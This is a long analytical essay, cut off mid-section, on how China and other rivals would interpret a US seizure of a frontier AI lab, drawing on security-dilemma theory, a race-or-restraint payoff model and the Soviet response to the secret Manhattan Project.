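# How rival states would read a government seizure of a leading AI lab

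## What a seizure would be, and what a rival would have to judge

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, all of which belong to private shareholders. In a seizure, or hard nationalization, the government would take ownership or direct command of a lab, including its staff, computers and models. The models are the easiest of these to take away because a trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with a copy and enough chips can run.

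No government had seized a frontier lab by December 2026. If the United States did so, other governments, above all China's, would have to decide what the seizure meant before they could see its results. They might read it as a bid to win a military race, an attempt to stop something dangerous, or a formality that changed little. A state that mistakes a safety measure for a weapons programme may start a weapons programme of its own, which is one form of what international relations scholars call the security dilemma.

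The idea of a seizure became more politically realistic in 2026, partly because of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military use of the company's models, and partly because of Anthropic's model Mythos. Anthropic judged Mythos so good at finding software flaws that it withheld the model from the public and gave it only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. The Cairo Review's summer 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a company that restricts a model this way has already conceded the main premise of state control, that some capabilities matter too much for an ordinary product launch.

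### From reporting duties to ownership

Most of what a state can do to a lab falls well short of seizure. Under soft nationalization, the lab stays private while the state gains a growing say over who can access the lab's models and how they are released, secured and used by the military. The Cairo Review predicts that American control will tighten in stages, from visibility to conditional permission to operational integration, and that seizure will become a serious option only if those stages fail or a crisis intervenes.

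A government can gain visibility into a lab through something as mild as a reporting requirement. President Biden's 2023 executive order imposed one under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. Developers of powerful models had to share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters, but they kept making the decisions.

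President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added government access to the models themselves, but only for companies that agree to give it. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, uses classified tests of cyber capability to decide which systems count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom they can choose together with officials. Under one clause, the section does not authorize any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

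Something close to conditional permission emerged anyway. In mid-2026 the government ordered a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, because officials believed someone had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic maintained the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. According to The Cairo Review, cloud providers, labs, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised a decision, and nobody could say who had final authority. By early July the government had also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Tom's Hardware reported.

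With operational integration, the lab's work and the state's begin to merge. According to The Cairo Review, Anthropic placed engineers inside the NSA. Press reports in early June described the agency using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks.

A government can own all or part of a company. The Trump administration holds a stake in the chipmaker Intel, which it bought with grant money left over from the CHIPS Act, a Biden-era subsidy law for the semiconductor industry. A guest on the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* explained that this needed no new appropriation from Congress. In 2009 an earlier administration went further and took a majority stake in General Motors to keep the carmaker in business. Putting a frontier lab under state ownership and command would go further than either case, and there is no example of it.

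Ownership and control of a lab don't always go together. A treasury with five per cent of a lab's shares may have no say over its models, while a security agency that owns nothing may decide which models the public gets. A foreign analyst who watched only for a change of owner would miss most of what happened to American labs in 2026, and might greatly overestimate the importance of a share purchase.

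China's government has considerable control over private AI firms without owning them. It directs them through plans, procurement, licensing and party channels, a method The Cairo Review calls state steering. Beijing therefore has little need to seize a lab, and a blunt takeover could drive away the researchers who make the lab valuable.

### Where matters stood in December 2026

Talk of public ownership grew quickly in June. On 5 June Trump told reporters that the American public might become a partner in the AI companies, and would like AI better as a result, "because we're leading China". He wanted to keep that lead and had already discussed the idea with company representatives, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump to meet with AI companies as White House explores public stake*. Axios reported in *Trump* (2026) that industry supporters of the idea had stakes of 1 to 5 per cent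 in mind. OpenAI then suggested a 5 per cent stake for the government, in talks that a person familiar with them described as very preliminary. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic was not in talks about equity.

Senator Bernie Sanders wanted ten times as much, required by law. His bill, introduced on 18 June, would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock, and put the shares into a public fund worth an estimated $7 trillion. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could block company decisions they thought harmful. Sanders said in his announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, that the American people "must have the ability to slow it down".

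One sponsor of government shares in AI companies linked them to staying ahead of China, while another wanted them to slow AI development. Even a small stake would give the government conflicting incentives. Axios calculated in *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) that 2 per cent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a reason to help the company grow. The government would also have a financial interest in its own decisions about whether to limit a model's release, a problem Axios raised in *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

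None of these proposals had become law by December, but the government had expanded its means of controlling AI. On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented this as the start of an era. The White House released a voluntary accord with industry the same day, and the vice president praised working with the companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

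By early December the Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors, and Congress was considering three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require official approval before any release of an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the act would in effect formalize what the administration was already doing. If they are right, a foreign ministry that relied on the June order's clause against licensing would have been wrong about American practice within six months.

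Commentators were meanwhile arguing over full nationalization, mostly on domestic grounds. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders point out that the founders of both labs feared unrestrained corporate AI and then gave in to the same market incentives. They argue that under public ownership the models could serve democratic values. The journalist Spencer Ackerman does not make nationalization conditional on the markets rejecting the labs. His *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs, and a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), calls for expropriating the companies without rescuing their owners.

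Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects both hard and soft versions of government control. He argues that markets show which ideas work, and that officials who own AI systems would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches deserve support. In his view, broad taxes or general regulation could address the public's worries with fewer drawbacks. According to The Cairo Review, a takeover would also raise practical questions that no one could settle quickly, including questions about compensation, liability, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional law.

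Thierer's objection is strongest if the government wants faster progress and much weaker if it wants a halt, since slower development is then the aim. A rival that agreed with Thierer would expect a seizure to slow the American lab, and might privately welcome it.

### Why the act shows and the motive does not

A government might seize a lab to halt a system it thought dangerous, or to win a race with rivals. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes such a race as the "US National Project," in which Washington tries to build advanced AI first and establish unilateral control over its development worldwide. A government might also fear that spies or criminals would steal the model's weights, want assured military access after a company had refused some uses, or want a share of the profits for the public.

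Most of these seizures would look much the same from outside in their first days. Whether officials wanted to stop a dangerous system, prevent theft or obtain a weapon, they would take charge of the data centres, cut off outside users and forbid staff to publish or travel. Only profit-sharing would look different, since it requires a transfer of shares but no guards, though the Sanders bill would transfer voting power as well as money.

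Official explanations would be of limited help in judging the motive for a seizure, because rivals know that a government in a race has every reason to talk about safety. Governments also tend to have several motives at once. The June order mentions the defence of computer networks and "our global AI dominance" in the same sentence, and both aims may well have been sincere. Motives can also change with the government. A president who seizes a lab to shut down a model leaves the next president a state-owned lab, with the weights and chips still in it, so a rival that judged the first president's motive correctly could still have good reason to prepare for a different one later.

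The Fable 5 restriction is a small instance of the problem. On its face it restrained an American company, but an analyst in the Cairo Review expects Beijing to see it as further evidence that the labs belong to a national-security system that includes cloud providers, intelligence agencies and the White House. Although one forecast about Chinese opinion should not carry much weight alone, the inference is easy to follow, because a state that can restrict a model can also use it.

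### Three readings and five answers

On the race reading, the United States has begun a state programme to gain a decisive lead, and the rival has limited time. On the halt reading, American officials have seen something that frightened them. On the formality reading, the lab already served the state, and only its formal status has changed. Governments that steer their own firms readily adopt the formality reading. Many analysts in the United States take a similar view of China's private labs, which they regard as effectively nationalized.

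Analysts differ on how much a rival's reading of a seizure matters. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt, rate the risk of war as high under a US National Project, middling under light regulation and low under a halt. These ratings are their own judgements, and the low one is for a halt that many countries agree on and can verify. It would not necessarily apply if Washington halted a single lab without announcing it.

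The rival can copy the seizure by starting a state programme of its own. It can spy to learn what the lab has and what the new owners intend. It can sabotage the project, threaten to do so, or offer to negotiate. It can also do nothing beyond what it had already planned.

A rival's reading of the seizure does not alone determine its response. A government convinced that a race is on may copy the seizure, but if it is far behind it may prefer sabotage or a treaty. One that believes the seizure is meant to halt development may negotiate, or may use the pause to catch up. It may also send more spies to learn what the Americans found. Copying might not even be visible. The Cairo Review lists evidence that American labs had crossed a dangerous threshold among the conditions that could push Beijing towards harder control, but the first moves would probably be tighter licensing, deeper party involvement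 and control over who gets computing power. These could amount to a seizure in substance, and an American analyst waiting for a formal takeover could miss it.

### What to ask of a past case

Since no government has yet seized a frontier lab, the evidence must come from other acts that rivals had to interpret: secret weapons projects, a bomb used in war, a weapons programme given up, government technology plans, and the American AI policies of the last few years. Asking four questions about each case helps us avoid slipping into a story in which one state acts and another reacts.

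1. What did the rival already know before the act became visible?
2. What did the visible act add to that knowledge?
3. What did the rival then do?
4. Would it have done so anyway?

If a rival's spies had described a project in detail, the rival already knew about it before the public unveiling. The unveiling may still have shown that the technology worked or that its owner was willing to use it, or it may have humiliated leaders who had been content to wait.

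The fourth question is the hardest, because no record exists of what would have happened without the act. A decision made before the act cannot be a response to it. If a state had already committed money and people, that suggests it had already chosen its course. A sudden change in the size or speed of an existing effort suggests that the act did matter, even if the effort would have continued without it. Leaders' explanations deserve more caution, since a government that has long wanted a weapon will find it convenient to say that its rival left it no choice.

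## Two theories of how states read each other's precautions

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which the steps one state takes to be safer make others less safe, so that they respond in kind, even if nobody wants a fight. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) compares states with householders, who can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone except burglars. States seldom have such harmless precautions. Britain before the First World War needed a navy to protect its shipping, but a navy big enough for that could also cut off other countries' trade and isolate their colonies. British ministers complained that Germany's new fleet could only be meant for use against them. Jervis thinks they were right about the fleet but overlooked how much German trade their own navy could already cut off.

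Promises don't solve the problem, because no authority stands above states to enforce them and no government can bind its successors. Suppose American officials seized a lab only to stop thieves from copying its weights. The United States would be safer, but its government would also control the model, and Chinese officials would have to plan for that even if they fully believed the stated motive.

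The dilemma gets worse when leaders don't realize they are in it. At the Senate's 1949 hearings on the treaty that created NATO, Senator Tom Connally asked whether a nation that was not planning aggression had any reason to fear the treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said no and quoted the Bible's line about the guilty fleeing when no man pursues. Jervis argues that this reasoning is dangerous because a state that assumes its rival knows it is peaceful will take any objection as proof of bad intentions. An American president who thought a seizure was obviously about safety could read a Chinese protest the same way.

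### Sticks, carrots and opposite mistakes

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis described two ways such misjudgements can lead to war, now known as the spiral model and the deterrence model. An MIT OpenCourseWare handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, explains them in terms of sticks and carrots.

In the spiral model, trouble starts when one state threatens or punishes another, expecting it to behave better. The target becomes frightened or angry, so it widens its aims or becomes readier to use force. The first state decides that it was too mild and punishes harder. Two countries with only minor differences can end up at war this way. The model recommends conciliation because it assumes that the target is a security seeker, a state that would accept the status quo if it believed others would too.

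In the deterrence model, a defender makes a concession and expects goodwill in return, but its rival concludes that its threats worked and makes more of them. When the defender finally stands firm, the rival doesn't believe it, pushes too far and sets off a war. The model implies that states should stand firm from the start. According to Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, the model assumes that the rival is highly expansionist and shares few interests with the defender. It also assumes that the rival sees concessions as weakness, expects a state that is weak on one issue to be weak on others, and knows that the defender is peaceful.

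Under that last assumption, Beijing would be certain that Washington wanted only safety, so an American show of strength could not scare it into arming, and any Chinese build-up would have to come from ambition. The spiral model drops the assumption, so the same build-up could come from fear.

The two models therefore make opposite predictions about a seizure. If Washington took over a lab and announced that it would go faster, the spiral model predicts that Chinese leaders who had been content with a slower pace would start a crash programme, a top-priority state effort that diverts money, people and materials from other uses to save time. Washington would then feel vindicated. On the deterrence model, the same leaders would see resolve and become more careful. If Washington instead shut down the lab's best AI system, the spiral model predicts that a frightened rival that believed the shutdown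 was real would have less reason to hurry. On the deterrence model, an ambitious rival would think Washington was losing its nerve and use the time to catch up.

The handout allows that both approaches may work, or that neither may. The choice matters most when one would help and the other would backfire, since which one helps depends on the kind of rival. Partly because of how they understood the origins of the First World War, British leaders in the 1930s believed Hitler had limited grievances that a fair settlement could satisfy. Jervis, a leading theorist of spirals, says their policy was well designed for a Germany that accepted the status quo, but that it "helped destroy Europe".

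Scholars also disagree about whether a spiral requires anyone to make a mistake. A companion handout from MIT OpenCourseWare reserves the term "spiral model" for conflicts driven by misperception, and separates these from tragic conflicts that come from security competition. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, by contrast, presents the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model. The difference would matter after a seizure because a phone call between presidents might clear up a misperception, but would do little to reassure a rival that understood the motive correctly and feared the capability anyway.

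### What a small change in trust can do

Jervis explains the logic with a story from Rousseau about a stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch the stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Each hunter prefers to stay for the stag, but only if he can rely on the others to stay. Game theorists also call this an assurance game.

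Real officials have reasoned in much this way. In a 1903 memorandum, the British army considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both did, they would spend a good deal of money and be no better off. The army concluded that Britain should build. Jervis points out that the memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, an omission that strongly biased the analysis.

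In the AI version of this choice, two states each decide whether to race or hold back. The table gives illustrative values of each outcome for one state, and the other faces the same values.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the state's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is at least as good as racing only when 4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, so *p* must be at least 2/3.

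Suppose Beijing puts the chance of American restraint at 0.75. Holding back has an expected value of 3 for Beijing and racing 2.75, so it holds back. Then Washington seizes a lab, and Beijing lowers its estimate to 0.6. Holding back is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so Beijing races. It is still a security seeker that prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome, but it races because its estimate, which nobody can measure, fell by 15 percentage points.

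A drop of the same size from 0.95 to 0.8 would not have changed Beijing's choice, and neither would one from 0.5 to 0.35, since Beijing would already be racing. The effect of a visible act therefore depends heavily on what the rival believed beforehand. A seizure that Beijing took for a genuine halt could also push the estimate back above the threshold.

The threshold depends on how bad it would be to hold back alone, which Jervis considers the strongest force behind the dilemma. If that outcome were worth −4 instead of 0, because the rival's lead would be permanent, Beijing would need to be about 86 per cent sure of American restraint before it held back. It was only 75 per cent sure before the seizure, so it would already have been racing. If falling behind were unpleasant but survivable, with a value of 1, the threshold would drop to 50 per cent and Beijing could still hold back after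 the seizure.

American officials once had this argument about the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to withstand a Soviet lead. Supporters thought that if the Russians got there first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Both groups wanted the country to be safe, and they disagreed mainly about how dangerous it would be to come second.

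Washington makes the same calculation about Beijing. Once Beijing starts to race, Washington also expects less restraint from China, and the lab it seized as a precaution becomes the start of an American race programme. Both countries then get an outcome worth 2 when they could have had 4.

### Where state-run AI falls on Jervis's map

Jervis thinks the severity of a security dilemma depends mainly on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether other states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. If defence is easier and looks different from offence, a combination he calls doubly stable, states that want only safety can have it without frightening anyone. If attack is easier and all preparations look alike, which he calls doubly dangerous, peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and have reason to strike first.

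Leaders' beliefs about attack and defence can matter more than the facts. In 1914 trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage, but most decision makers expected a short war that would reward whoever moved first. They behaved as if they were in the doubly dangerous world, though Jervis argues that they would have been in the doubly stable one if they had understood the weapons they already owned.

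Nuclear weapons seem to offer some protection from this. No country can block a nuclear attack, but an attacker would be destroyed in turn, and Jervis treats the result as equivalent to an advantage for the defence. A state whose missiles would survive a first strike doesn't need to match everything its rival builds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts worry advanced AI could remove this protection, by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building an impenetrable missile defence. But it also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if they used superintelligence (AI far more capable than people across most intellectual work).

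If Fearon is right and Chinese leaders agree with him, they could wait without much risk to see what a seizure led to. But his being right would have little effect on their response, at least in the short run, if they didn't agree.

State-run AI is hard to classify as either defensive or offensive. A model such as Mythos is equally useful for repairing software flaws and for exploiting them. Jervis's clearest examples of purely defensive equipment are things that can't move, such as fortifications, whereas anyone with a model's weights can copy it to a data centre in another country.

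Jervis also notes that a new railway or port alarms the neighbours more if it has no commercial value, because then only a military purpose is left. A private lab's data centres have an obvious commercial explanation, since the company sells access to its models. If the government seized the lab and closed it to customers, that explanation would disappear, even if officials had closed it because they thought the model was dangerous. A seizure meant as a halt could therefore make the lab look more like a weapons programme. Secrecy would make this worse. Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist at MIT, lists tighter secrecy about foreign and defence policy among the effects of a world in which conquest is fairly easy.

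Some steps are easier to recognize as defensive. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest that governments could likewise share methods for keeping AI under control, because no state gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Unlike permissive action links, which don't make warheads more destructive, a method that makes an AI system more obedient may also make it more useful to an army.

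*Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* reports that critics doubt whether the approach is useful at all. At the disarmament talks between the world wars, the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that practical people could still see that some weapons lay well to one side of the line, even if the line was not sharp. His answer was a good one for forts and heavy artillery, but it is much less convincing for a general-purpose model, which can be used for both offense and defense.

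### Why AI may sharpen the dilemma

Rendall and colleagues think AI adds to the problem partly because it is hard to measure. A government can photograph planes and missiles, but tests of what an AI system can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments can therefore reach different conclusions about who is ahead, and both may enter a confrontation expecting to win. One of them may already have lost control of its networks to a cyberattack it never noticed.

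They also worry that if AI systems help build better ones, which then help build still better ones, a modest lead could become decisive before a rival had time to respond. States have gone to war in the past because they feared being overtaken. Rendall and colleagues see some reasons to doubt that AI would lead to such a war. Politicians without concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to picture the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless.

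A seizure would weaken both of these reasons. A government that takes over one of its most valuable companies because of what a model can do has shown that it no longer thinks of the matter as science fiction. Its rival would find it harder to keep thinking so, or to see the work in those data centres as harmless.

Rendall and colleagues most fear that the winner of a race might lose control of the AI, perhaps because it cut corners on safety in its hurry. In the game above, this risk lowers the value of mutual racing. If mutual racing were worth 1 instead of 2, the threshold for restraint would fall from 2/3 to 1/2, and the drop from 0.75 to 0.6 would no longer push Beijing into a race. If it were worth less than holding back alone, no seizure could frighten Beijing into racing. So a government that fears losing control should be harder to provoke into racing.

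Governments may not think this way. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Fear of losing control encourages caution while fear of falling behind discourages it, and a seizure could easily strengthen both fears.

### A rival that races regardless

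The best argument for the deterrence model is that China's leaders may want dominance for its own sake, in which case they will race whatever Washington does. In the game, racing alone is worth more to such leaders than mutual restraint, so its payoff rises from 3 to, say, 5. Racing is then worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than 4*p* for every possible value of *p*, so no amount of trust would persuade them to hold back. American restraint would leave the United States with a payoff of 0, and an American seizure would do no diplomatic harm, because China would have raced anyway.

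Other considerations strengthen the case. The MIT handout warns that concessions are especially risky when the thing conceded is cumulative, because the rival can then use it to take what it previously could not. AI that speeds up AI development is about as cumulative as a resource can be. The handout also warns that appeasing strong states is more dangerous, because they are more likely to think their threats produced the concession. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a healthy lead was the best route to safety, since a country that was well ahead could use part of its lead to make AI safe and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

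Rendall and colleagues reply that China does not obviously talk or behave as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". They see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race. They also cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that actors associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from the tech industry, which stands to benefit. The US government has also allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful H200 chips to China, which would be odd if it were sure that it was in a race. Rendall and colleagues concede something important by adding "in public", however, because a secret Chinese programme would be consistent with all of this evidence.

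Rendall and colleagues also find Aschenbrenner's plan optimistic. China would have to hold off attacking while the United States pulled ahead, then either accept American terms or be disarmed with tolerable losses. The American government would also have to care about a safety regime once it had won, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

The argument itself also has a gap. In the deterrence model, firmness improves a rival's behaviour, but a rival that races whatever Washington does will respond to neither firmness nor restraint. The existence of such a rival would be a good reason for the United States to stay ahead, but no reason to expect a seizure to make Beijing back off. For a seizure to have that effect, China's leaders would have to be ambitious but willing to give up once the burden of racing became too great.

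China may be determined to race the United States in AI, and that possibility is serious enough to justify precautions. But if Washington wrongly assumes that China is racing, seizing a lab to win that race could start one.

### Finding out which rival one faces

Glaser thinks the most important case is a rival that is both insecure and greedy, where greed means a desire to expand for reasons other than safety. The spiral model describes a state that is insecure but not greedy, and the deterrence model describes one that is greedy but secure, so neither covers this case. China's leaders, for example, might want to dominate AI and also fear an America that did. Threats would make such a rival more fearful, while concessions might encourage it to ask for more, so Washington would need to show resolve without adding to Beijing's insecurity. Glaser observes that a government unsure which kind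 of rival it faces may end up with much the same policy.

A rival's actions are a limited guide to its motives. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, points out that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or from fear of loss. If behaviour alone revealed the motive, states in a security dilemma would presumably recognise the dilemma and try to deal with it. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, Western leaders concluded that Stalin would run high risks to expand the communist world. Evidence available decades later suggests that he approved the invasion only because he was convinced the United States would not resist. He was willing to expand when the risk looked low, which called for a different response than a willingness to run high risks would have.

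Glaser suggests asking whether a state needed a capability for its own security. Other states are more likely to suspect its motives if it acquires offensive forces it did not need, though it may want something to trade away in arms talks or may be responding to domestic politics. After a seizure, Chinese analysts could ask whether Washington had to take command of the lab to achieve its stated aim, or whether licensing and better security would have been enough. They would learn more from acts that a government bent on racing would have to give up too much to imitate.

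Jervis's 1978 article also recommends inspection and dividing one large bargain into many small ones. At each stage, both sides can see whether the other has kept its word, and neither loses much if the other hasn't. A sudden seizure offers few chances for such checks. Soft nationalization offers more in principle, because it proceeds in steps, but only if the government lets outsiders see the steps.

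A seizure might also change Beijing's policy without changing any Chinese official's opinion of the United States. In Glaser's account, one state's military policy can affect another state by shifting the balance of power inside that state's government. A seizure might give those in China who had long wanted a state programme the argument they needed to get it. From Washington, this would look as though China's leaders had changed their minds.

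A state might take precautions against a rival even if it knew the rival's motives perfectly. Jervis describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in return for safety, but technology or fear of a shift in relative power prevents such a bargain. If a few months' lead in AI could become permanent, the United States and China might be in that position. Beijing could then understand exactly why Washington had seized a lab, agree that the reason was good, and still start its own programme.

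## The secret Manhattan Project and Soviet intelligence, 1940 to July 1945

The Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build an atomic bomb, shows how much a rival can learn about a programme that a state tries to hide. In 1942 the US Army took over work that university physicists had started, and at its peak the project employed more than 100,000 people. The United States and the Soviet Union were allies against Germany, but the Americans told the Soviets nothing about the bomb until July 1945. By then Soviet intelligence had been reporting on Western bomb research for almost four years.

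Soviet physicists already understood much of the science. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus gives off more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. In 1941 Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of explosive material, as the historian David Holloway explains in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). Their calculation relied on a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Birmingham, had published openly. Peierls and Otto Frisch used the same work in the secret memorandum that led Britain to look into a bomb.

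In July 1940 three senior Soviet academicians warned Nikolai Bulganin, a deputy head of government, that Britain, the United States and Germany were working "feverishly" on nuclear energy, according to Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*. In February 1941 Victor Maslov asked for a military nuclear programme in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941), although leading Moscow scientists had strongly criticized the idea. Most Soviet experts thought any practical use was at least 15 to 20 years away. Officials had therefore heard that a bomb might be possible before any spy told them, but they had little reason to think anyone could build one soon.

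### What the silence gave away

Published research alerted governments to the possibility of a bomb before secrecy did. In 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues in America, Britain and France to stop publishing on chain reactions, mainly because he feared what Germany would do with the results. The plan collapsed when a French group published anyway. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, the French results prompted official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

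American physicists finally began withholding fission research in mid-1940. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission, and his committee held back the sensitive ones. The government had no part in this. When Szilard asked the official uranium committee for help that April, an admiral suggested that the scientists might censor themselves.

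The censorship protected some valuable results. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it a good moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor so the chain reaction can continue. German scientists measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and gave up on it. Soviet scientists did not seriously consider carbon at first.

But the gap in the journals also showed that someone had research to protect. Georgy Flerov, a young physicist training as an air force engineer, was among those who noticed. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being hit by a neutron, and they had reported this in the American journal *Physical Review*. Flerov may have had a personal reason to check for replies, since JF Ptak Science Books describes the paper as important to hundreds of physicists but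 publicly invisible after publication. He found no new work on fission in the foreign journals and concluded that the Americans, British and Germans were building weapons.

Flerov spoke at a seminar in Kazan, wrote to officials, and sent his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov, pages of calculations with a sketch of a bomb. Kurchatov did not answer. In April 1942 Flerov wrote to Stalin, warning that once the West had the bomb "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work. Nobody knows whether Stalin saw this famous letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. Shamberg thinks it added to existing intelligence reports but was not decisive.

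The silence probably had more effect through the intelligence service. Colonel Leonid Kvasnikov, who headed its scientific and technical department, noticed the same gap and drew the same conclusion, so he told Soviet officers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany to find out where uranium research was going on.

Flerov was right that the Americans were working on a bomb by the time he wrote, but their silence didn't prove it. When that silence began in 1940, they had no bomb project to hide. A group of worried physicists had agreed among themselves to keep results from Germany. If the staff of a seized AI lab stopped publishing, foreign researchers would also have to guess why. They might take longer to notice the change, because frontier labs already keep many of their methods secret.

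### A report too good to trust

Spies soon provided stronger evidence than the silence had. The British government had set up a committee of six physicists, code-named MAUD, to check Frisch and Peierls's argument. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was feasible with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium, which has a much larger share of the rare form that splits easily. It estimated that the work would take two to three years. Churchill decided to go ahead, and the British shared the findings with American scientists.

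The report reached Moscow in October 1941. Holloway names the source as John Cairncross, one of five Cambridge graduates who spied for the Soviet Union, though in his book, as quoted in a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that it was "almost certainly" Cairncross. Shamberg credits Donald Maclean, another of the five, with a message from London about a meeting on 16 September at which officials heard that a bomb could be ready in two years. But Shamberg's details point towards Cairncross, who was private secretary to Lord Hankey, the meeting's chairman.

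Whoever sent the information, the Soviet government learned of the British decision within weeks and did nothing. German troops were advancing on Moscow, which was more urgent than a weapon that might exist in three years. Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police and foreign intelligence, also suspected a trap because the material from the Cambridge spies seemed too good to be real. According to Shamberg, Stalin doubted that a bomb could be so destructive and assumed that someone wanted to divert scarce Soviet resources from the war.

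Their suspicion was logical and could easily recur. A state has good reason to leak false news of a powerful new weapon to a rival short of money and scientists, because the rival may waste both pursuing it. The more impressive a stolen document looks, the more likely it seems to have been planted. Beijing might be just as suspicious of a stolen copy of an American AI lab's secret test results.

More reports arrived over the winter. On 10 March 1942 Beria's commissariat prepared a letter to Stalin, reporting that the British high command considered the military use of uranium solved in principle and recommending that the Soviet Union coordinate its own nuclear work. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb geographies*, credit secret reports like these with overturning the assumption that a bomb was far off. The change was slow, and Stalin signed no order until 28 September 1942, almost a year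 after the MAUD report arrived.

News of German work on a bomb, which reached Stalin by a different route, seems to have done most to prompt the September order. The government consulted several scientists without telling them what the spies had found, and the physicist Abram Ioffe then drafted the order. The first Soviet step towards a bomb was therefore at least partly a response to Germany, even though the most detailed evidence concerned two allies. American officials who later saw the order only as a response to their own project would have misread it.

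### A laboratory of 74 people

According to Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, the order told the Academy of Sciences to resume research on atomic energy and to report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb was possible, but not to build one. In February 1943 the State Defence Committee, the small group that ran the war, set up a project to pursue military uses, and Kurchatov became its scientific director. His laboratory, Laboratory No. 2, dates from 12 April.

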